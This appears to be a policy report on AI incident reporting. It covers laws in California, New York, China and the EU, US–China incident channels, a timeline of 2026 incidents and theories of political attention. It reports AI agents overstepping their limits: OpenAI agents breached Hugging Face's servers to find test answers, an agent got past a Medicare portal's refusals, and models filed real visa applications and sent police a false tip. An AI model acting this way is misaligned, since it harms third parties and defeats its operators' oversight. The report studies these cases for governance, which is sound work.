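California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

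Developers send other information confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response and houses California's cybersecurity centre. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that cover what a company does with a model before selling it. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

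The definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company but injured nobody.

The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office may share them with the federal government, which could then learn of incidents that no federal law requires companies to disclose. From January 2027, the office must also publish an annual summary without names.

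New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, now resembles California's law after amendments. It uses the same thresholds of computing power and revenue but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already receives notices of cyber incidents from banks and insurers within 72 hours. That experience should help, but questioning banks about stolen customer records does little to prepare staff to judge whether a model has deceived its developer.

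Illinois's SB 315 appears to combine reporting with audits. Audits could make reports much more useful, because without them states such as California and New York depend on a company to recognise an incident and describe it honestly. But state offices have no classified threat information and no testing teams like those at UK AISI, so they would struggle to judge an auditor's technical work.

The state duties may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. The states would lose little if a federal law imposed equivalent duties, but a federal law that replaced the duties with voluntary arrangements would end the only routine reporting on frontier models required by law in the United States.

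### China

Chinese law gives officials broad access to developers' information. Rules from 2023 require companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. During an inspection, the companies must explain where their training data came from, how much there was, how they labelled it and how the algorithm works, and must give the inspectors technical help.

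Headlines in Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, show that the filing system is in use, with Shanghai and Beijing announcing newly filed services two or three at a time between June and September 2026. But the system was built mainly to control what models say to the public. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks for developers to check, including subversive content, discrimination and infringements of privacy. It does not require them to measure whether a model would help someone design a pathogen or break into a network, so a developer can pass the review without anyone having tested for these dangers, which are the ones that most concern UK AISI.

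Other Chinese laws could fill some of the gap. Companies have to report many software flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and serious cyber incidents to the internet regulator within hours. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to assist intelligence work. An intelligence service that wanted to examine an unreleased DeepSeek model would have a legal basis for asking, and the company would find it very hard to refuse.

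It is not publicly known whether China's security services routinely see unreleased models, whether anyone in government tests them for biological or cyber capabilities, or what developers tell officials privately. Even with wide powers to demand information, Chinese officials may not know everything the country's companies know, because they have to know what to ask for. Developers in China may also overlook a capability, as American developers do.

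Beijing's interest appears to be moving towards security. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can hack. To enforce these controls, officials would have to test which tools can hack or require developers to tell them.

### Have legal duties added anything?

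The EU provides the best evidence that the law can get companies to tell a regulator things they would otherwise have described in their own way or kept to themselves. If the Euronews report is right, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found the documents inadequate and asked for more under threat of a fine. OpenAI had also notified the EU under the AI Act of the attack on Hugging Face, according to a Euractiv headline.

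The evidence does not show what the Commission learned, because the Commission has not published the replies and even a long reply can contain little new information. California's reports on internal use should give officials new information, since earlier voluntary arrangements focused on models intended for release. But these reports are also confidential, and the first public summary will omit the companies' names.

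Voluntary access has so far given outsiders more information about dangerous capabilities than legal requirements have. A reporting duty would not have revealed Astra's unauthorised attacks in UK AISI's simulation, because OpenAI did not know about them until the institute ran the test. The Commission has the legal power to run such tests but is still building the facilities.

Legal powers have a clearer advantage over voluntary testing when companies don't want to cooperate. Voluntary testing gives governments the most information about developers that expect to benefit from it, while the EU could question companies that had skipped its informal talks, including Chinese ones. DeepSeek, for example, has no obvious reason to give UK AISI an unreleased model, but it has to answer the Commission if it wants to sell in Europe.

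The threat of fines may make companies less open with regulators. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative, but companies that now face fines will probably let lawyers write more of their answers. A British tester may hear about an awkward result by telephone from an engineer weeks before a regulator would get a carefully worded letter about it. The best arrangement would probably give governments a legal right of access and technical staff who could usually get information without using it.

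### What governments tell one another

Ten members, including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have run several joint tests. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, on Meta's Llama 3.1. Later tests compared how well safeguards held up in different languages and ways to test agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber risks.

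The institutes learned from these exercises how small differences in method change a result, which matters if one country is to rely on another's tests. But the exercises mainly used models that were already publicly available, and they did not give Kenya or Singapore early access to an American company's next model. Bilateral agreements come closer to providing early access. The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models together, and Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 to cooperate on evaluation. The memorandum alone does not show that Japan has tested any model before release.

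Secret findings would more naturally pass through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The members' cyber agencies have published joint advice on securing AI systems, but it is not public whether the NSA tells its partners which models it has placed above its classified threshold. The White House's request about British testers suggests that even Britain, the closest US ally, may have to wait.

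In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including the UK, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It is mainly about keeping goods, software and knowledge away from hostile governments, and China's foreign ministry criticised it as an exclusive "small circle". According to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026), the signatories also plan joint working groups, including one on AI safety and resilience. It is too early to say whether that group will share information about particular models.

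### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first tried to hold official talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. The American delegation wanted to discuss systems escaping human control. The Chinese side treated this as theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

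Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. He left out chip controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), and so avoided the subject that had derailed the talks in Switzerland. China's commerce ministry counted the discussion as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and placed it within their trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials therefore lead on both sides, which helps keep the dialogue going but gives it no obvious connection to the people who test models.

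After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost the same. The Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote AI, and promised the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November".

Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is less risky than sharing results, but the NSA's classified cyber tests would presumably still stay out of any exchange.

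Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An oral agreement that only one side has described is weak, particularly when the two sides could easily mean different things by "involved".

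It is uncertain whether the promised November exchange took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the next discussion should cover what developers must do before they release a system. By early December neither government seems to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th. It may have happened quietly, or officials may have decided that the talks in Shenzhen were enough. Relations were tense by then. Washington had introduced new chip controls, and on 4 December China's foreign ministry warned of a "technological iron curtain".

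The United States and China have agreed on the incident channel, but there is no public sign that anyone has used it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. That seems right, because an official who receives a first warning about an American AI agent in a Chinese power company's network has to decide quickly whether the agent got there by accident or the warning is a cover story.

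Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought one might follow if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but would also make each government admit more embarrassing failures by its own companies, so it is easier to imagine them accepting Chan's.

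Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. China can order its companies to report. In the United States, California's definition of a reportable incident leaves out many in which nobody is hurt, and the federal warning system that the Super Intelligence Force began planning in October relies on companies to report voluntarily. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese network, the White House could warn Beijing only after the developer noticed the break-in and decided to report it.

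## How and when do governments learn of AI security incidents?

Governments have mostly learned of AI security incidents from the developers, weeks or months after the event. In the best-documented case, OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare website 84 days earlier. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the break-in and another 30 to report it. A legal deadline for reporting would have removed only part of that delay, and no US federal law clearly set one. Since then, the White House has demanded prompt reports, signed a voluntary accord with six companies and encouraged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents.

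### When governments found out

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers use Anthropic's Claude for espionage | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | 13 November 2025 |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August 2026 | Unclear | By 9 October | By 9 October |
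| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 or 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's part in it, 21 July |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July 2026 | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |

Officials seem to have learned of an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign sooner than of any other incident that developers reported themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes had Chinese state backing used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations, including government agencies, and got into a small number of them. In the ten days after noticing the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts, notified victims and coordinated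 with authorities. It disclosed the campaign to the public about two months after noticing it.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach before OpenAI, whose agents had caused it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents got into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

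Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI worked out that they were probably its own on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the start of the intrusion. For several days, then, investigators had a report of an attack by unidentified AI agents, while OpenAI, which could have identified them, had not realised they were probably its own. OpenAI's public account of 21 July and later updates (OpenAI, 2026) described working with outside security experts and researchers but did not mention notifying any government, although OpenAI did notify the EU at some point.

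The Medicare case has the most complete timeline, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got in anyway and read non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that these files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

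OpenAI's security team found the break-in while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled emails show that the team had recorded it by the 12th. OpenAI spent the next month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September it wrote to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for public tips about security flaws.

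The Australian government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that staff took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email, and that the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese rightly complained about OpenAI's delay and its use of a public mailbox, but he also had to ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the break-in, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

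On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI gave its account of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed security incidents of its own. OpenAI's account had probably prompted Anthropic to look for them. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. Meta made a similar admission in the same weeks.

In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents. In one, it had given a model a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the department processed none of the 20 incomplete applications. One dated from May and the other 19 from August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.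 Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed it only in late September, and the police complained of a delay of about two months.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked about it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) uses this case and the Medicare case to argue that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

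Anthropic seems to have told officials about foreign hackers faster than it or OpenAI told them about incidents involving their own agents. Embarrassment may explain some of the difference, since catching Chinese spies reflects well on a company. But developers also watch their customers more closely than their own tests. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual protections off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it found the Medicare break-in only by searching old records. Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and the typical delay would be longer if it included incidents that no one has noticed.

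### Gaps in the law

Most laws on cyber incidents require the victim to report. Every US state requires organisations to tell people if someone has obtained certain personal data about them. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Since 2023, companies listed on US stock markets have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. This requirement covers attacks on the companies' own systems.

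These laws require the victim to report, which suits ordinary hacking because a criminal will not report himself. When an AI agent breaks in, it belongs to a known company that keeps records and may be willing to disclose what happened, yet the duty to report still falls on a victim who may not have noticed. In the Medicare case, it was doubtful whether even the victim had to report, because Australia's data-breach scheme applies when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, and the agent apparently saw no personal information.

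Criminal law does not easily fill the gap. The main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show if an AI agent acted without instructions. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such break-ins. That may go too far, because a victim could still sue over negligence or a defective product. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has pointed to product-liability law, and the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, told an interviewer, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). However, liability after the event does not give officials early warning.

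The newer laws written for AI developers put the duty to report on the right company, but they generally apply only once somebody has suffered serious harm. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold in their state's law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Fischer and Presta find that no known case has clearly met it, and that New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition. They also doubt that the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property. The European Commission has said the definition includes cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding.

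A threshold based on damage is a poor fit for national security. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, but it showed that agents could take over another company's servers without the agents' developer noticing. Officials would want to know that regardless of the repair costs.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published a definition that fits these cases better. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or ability to oversee it. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither requires harm to anyone outside the company. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so the visa applications would probably count and the 2025 espionage would not.

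The three agencies issued the definition with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. They advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls, to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and to find the cause of an incident before resuming work. They also set up channels for companies to share information about incidents and near misses.

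### What officials did next

The first response in Washington was the AI Kill Switch Act, which House members unveiled on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would let officials shut down dangerous models but would give them little new information about when to do so.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, criticized policymakers' reliance on voluntary disclosure and suggested questions for Congress to ask. One was whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had detected the breach first, which OpenAI's later reports largely answered. Another was what internal rules, if any, governed when OpenAI had to tell its leaders, affected parties or the government. The second question matters more for future incidents, because a company without such rules has to decide during a crisis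 whom to notify.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, according to Axios. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Both inquiries could uncover documents that a company would not volunteer, but they examine past events and do not give officials regular reports of new ones.

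When Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the Super Intelligence Force said that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. It did not say how it would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report. Clayton used the visa case to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat.

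At a meeting on 12 November, the force's officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, an unnamed official told Bloomberg. The official said the standards agencies use to decide when to take action might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information. This is a sensible worry, but the force had spent October warning the same companies of unspecified consequences. A developer deciding whether to report an incident now has both the October threat and the November recommendation of leniency to consider, and neither binds the agencies that could take it to court.

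Australia's response was narrower and more open. The government set up a taskforce to review the breach, consider whether anyone had committed a crime, and ask whether the law was adequate for what AI could now do. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, helped with a forensic investigation. Officials also decided to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected website.

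In October OpenAI was "contrite" before an Australian inquiry, according to The Straits Times. It also published an apology admitting that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and the breach has strengthened the case for it, according to Information Age. The emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, and they showed delays by both the government and the company. No comparable set of official records on the Hugging Face attack seems to have become public in the United States.

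### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, including stronger internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and model behaviour that developers did not intend.

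The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that broke it would mainly risk his displeasure and bad publicity. It may also face an indirect legal risk, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers and has sometimes treated a broken public promise as deception. But much of the accord concerns how companies organise themselves, and it would be hard to show that a consumer relied on that.

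The accord does little to get information to government faster. The signatories committed to finding and fixing security problems, but not to notifying regulators or meeting a deadline, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out. OpenAI could have honoured the accord in full and still taken a month to write to Services Australia. An outside auditor might have found the Medicare break-in sooner, though, if the audits cover the logs of internal tests.

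In November Clayton said that more companies might join and that he was working with the signatories on common standards. On 3 December the White House announced dates for the companies' internal arrangements, namely hiring auditors and convening board committees. Reporting is a separate project under Emil Michael, who told the November meeting that he was still working on protocols with the companies.

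### Proposals for a duty to report

Several proposals in Congress would require AI developers to report incidents or dangerous capabilities. A House bill from 25 June, before the summer's incidents became public, would cover dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which takes its provisions on frontier models from their longer draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists four more sponsors from both parties. The bill would combine incident reports with transparency rules and outside audits.

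Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, outside evaluators would also have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a catastrophe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) warns that the draft would override some state laws on incident reporting. If "major" is close to the harm thresholds in those laws, the draft would replace several weak duties with one federal duty that misses the same incidents. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

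A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, S. 5601, would use the Pentagon's buying power to require incident reports. It applies to companies that have or want AI defence contracts worth at least $100 million and that either have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. These contractors would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the defence secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress (The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*). The rest of the bill is mainly about spies, theft and sabotage, so it would do more to protect the models than to protect other people from them. It is debatable whether an AI agent's attack on a company like Hugging Face would count as an acute risk.

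None of these seems close to becoming law. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

Researchers had designed reporting systems before the 2026 incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI is a sector that can threaten national security, like nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and proposes a legal duty to report incidents. But the duty would apply after a model is deployed, and all five of the 2026 cases in the table above began in tests, so the regime could have missed them.

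GovAI recommends mandatory reports on near misses and on incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. It also recommends rules on what data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. These less prominent measures may matter most. If a 72-hour deadline had run from OpenAI's discovery on 11 August, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August, 27 days sooner than it did but still eight weeks after the break-in. In the Philadelphia case, a deadline would have saved days at most, because nearly all the delay came before Anthropic noticed. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agents on its servers, it could have called OpenAI on the first day.

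### Costs, candour and false alarms

Most of the work of reporting an incident is finding out what happened. A short notice is easy to write if the developer keeps good logs, but takes much more work if it has to search billions of old runs. The objection that reporting is burdensome is weak for a frontier developer, which needs the logs to fix its own systems. It is stronger for a small company, so Anthropic's proposed framework exempts developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

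Liability is a harder problem because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew and when, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested protecting developers from liability arising from participation in a reporting system. It also proposed that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually for participating in good faith. Liability protection that is too broad would let a careless company escape the consequences of an accident by reporting it.

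American aviation has a workable compromise between mandatory and confidential reporting. Aircraft operators must notify accident investigators immediately of crashes and certain serious incidents. For lesser events, pilots and others can send a confidential report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

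AI policy could copy aviation by separating the body that receives reports from the one that punishes. CAISI would be a natural recipient because it has no enforcement powers. The Super Intelligence Force is less suitable because the head of the FTC sits on it. Confidentiality would be harder to preserve than in aviation, where one pilot's report is hard to pick out among thousands. There are only a few frontier developers, so readers could identify the one behind an anonymous account of agents taking over a well-known company's servers. It might be better to protect developers by barring agencies from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving them free to act on what they learn elsewhere.

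Reports can also leak. ABC News later obtained OpenAI's email about Medicare, in which the company told the government that outsiders could run commands on the server without a password. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a government file of such reports would learn which attacks work and which companies are slow to notice them. Officials can reduce the risk by asking for only a brief notice at first, over a secure channel, and the technical details once the flaw is fixed. Sending every report separately to NIST, the NSA and CISA would increase the risk.

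The objection about over-reporting applies mainly to near misses. Agents constantly try forbidden actions in hacking tests, and a cautious lawyer could read "reasonably foreseeable" risk to cover thousands of blocked attempts. CAISI would struggle to read them all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other dangerous industries, considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. For frontier AI, a narrow mandatory rule could require developers to report within 72 hours of finding that their agent has entered an outside system without permission, whatever the damage. Developers could report near misses inside their own networks in periodic summaries, which would still show officials whether the same controls keep failing.

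## Does official attention keep pace with capabilities when there is no major incident?

Under the reporting rules before Congress, officials would learn about an AI incident after it happened. Governments also have to deal with dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, and their record on this since 2023 is mixed. The White House responded to ChatGPT in 2023 and to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, though neither had caused a disaster, and the second response took about two months. Between those responses, models became several times better at cyberattacks while federal policy on dangerous capabilities mostly went backwards. Officials reacted much more when a company made a capability hard to ignore than when test scores rose steadily.

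### Measuring attention and pace

Researchers can count several kinds of official attention, including executive orders, hearings, mentions of AI in legislative records, staff and budgets. A budget is better evidence of a government's priorities than a hearing, because money and staff are scarce, while a hearing takes little effort and obliges nobody to act. Counts also don't show whether an action strengthens or weakens safety rules, since an order that repeals a rule adds as much to the total as the order that created it.

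The simplest measure of pace is the number of days between a warning and an official response. The same delay matters more when a technology is changing faster, so it helps to convert days into doublings of capability. If a capability doubles every *T* months, a delay of *d* days spans *n* = *d* / (30.4 × *T*) doublings, and the capability grows by a factor of 2ⁿ in that time.

The best government estimate of *T* comes from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its narrow cyber tasks, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. The institute's February 2026 estimate is that this length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0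 months, and METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months.

The estimate is rough because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute has timed human experts on only some of its tasks. It also covers only cyber capability, the danger that is easiest to measure. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for biological weapons or loss of control.

A major incident here is one in which an AI system, or someone using one, did harm outside the developer that would count as serious even if AI had not been involved. Defining it as an event that officials noticed would be circular. No publicly known event before July 2026 clearly qualifies. The nearest is the 2025 espionage campaign, in which hackers using Claude broke into a small number of their roughly thirty targets.

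### Three theories of political attention

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, described policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately: problems, proposals and politics. *Public health policy and walking in England* explains that a "policy window" for major change opens when officials recognise a problem, have a suitable solution and find the political mood favourable. Officials can find problems in routine figures such as deaths or costs, but these often get attention only with the help of a crisis or a powerful symbol. According to *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, this effect soon passes unless firmer evidence supports it. In Kingdon's theory, AI models' rising cyber scores could change policy without a disaster, but only if someone had a proposal ready and the president was willing to listen.

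Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, puts more weight on focusing events, which are sudden and visible harms that draw attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, used natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples and found that most such events changed the dominant issues in their field. Interest groups often tried to expand or contain the issue afterwards. Birkland (2018) argued that Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too broad. Later researchers had mostly kept the narrower part of it, a sudden and unpredictable event that "bowls over everything on the agenda". If this theory is right, we should expect little progress on AI until something goes wrong. But Birkland's definition includes events that reveal the possibility of greater future harm, so a startling demonstration might qualify.

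Baumgartner and Jones observe in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that American policy can stay almost the same for years and then change dramatically, as it did when Congress created Medicare in 1965. Researchers who build on their work attribute this pattern to people ignoring many signals and overreacting to others. If the same is true of AI, official attention will stay flat for long periods while capabilities grow, and then rise sharply, perhaps too far.

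A disaster does not guarantee policy change either. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, a study of two centuries of Swiss flood policy, argues that a disaster is more likely to change policy if it happens nearby and exposes a failure in the existing approach.

These theories come largely from fields such as flooding and health care, where the danger usually changes slowly. If a government neglects its flood defences for a year, the river will be much the same afterwards. In that time, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows about sixfold, at one doubling every 4.7 months.

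### Biologists who raised the alarm early

Governments have sometimes acted on a dangerous technology before it hurt anyone. In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. No accident had prompted the appeal. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these ideas in June 1976, 23 months after the appeal. Congress considered several bills but passed none. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

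The dispute over H5N1 bird flu moved faster. In 2011 two research groups, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave important details out of the groups' papers. The scientists paused their work in January 2012, and in March the government told its agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The board then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full.

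The government took a stronger measure only after accidents. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for some experiments that could make the flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox. The government had created the advisory board itself in the years after the anthrax letters of 2001, partly in response to that attack.

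In both cases, as in spring 2026, people working on the technology warned about its risks. The government had more power to respond in the biology cases because it paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to grants without a new law. Frontier AI developers don't depend on government grants, and Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

### Attention before the danger, 2023 and 2024

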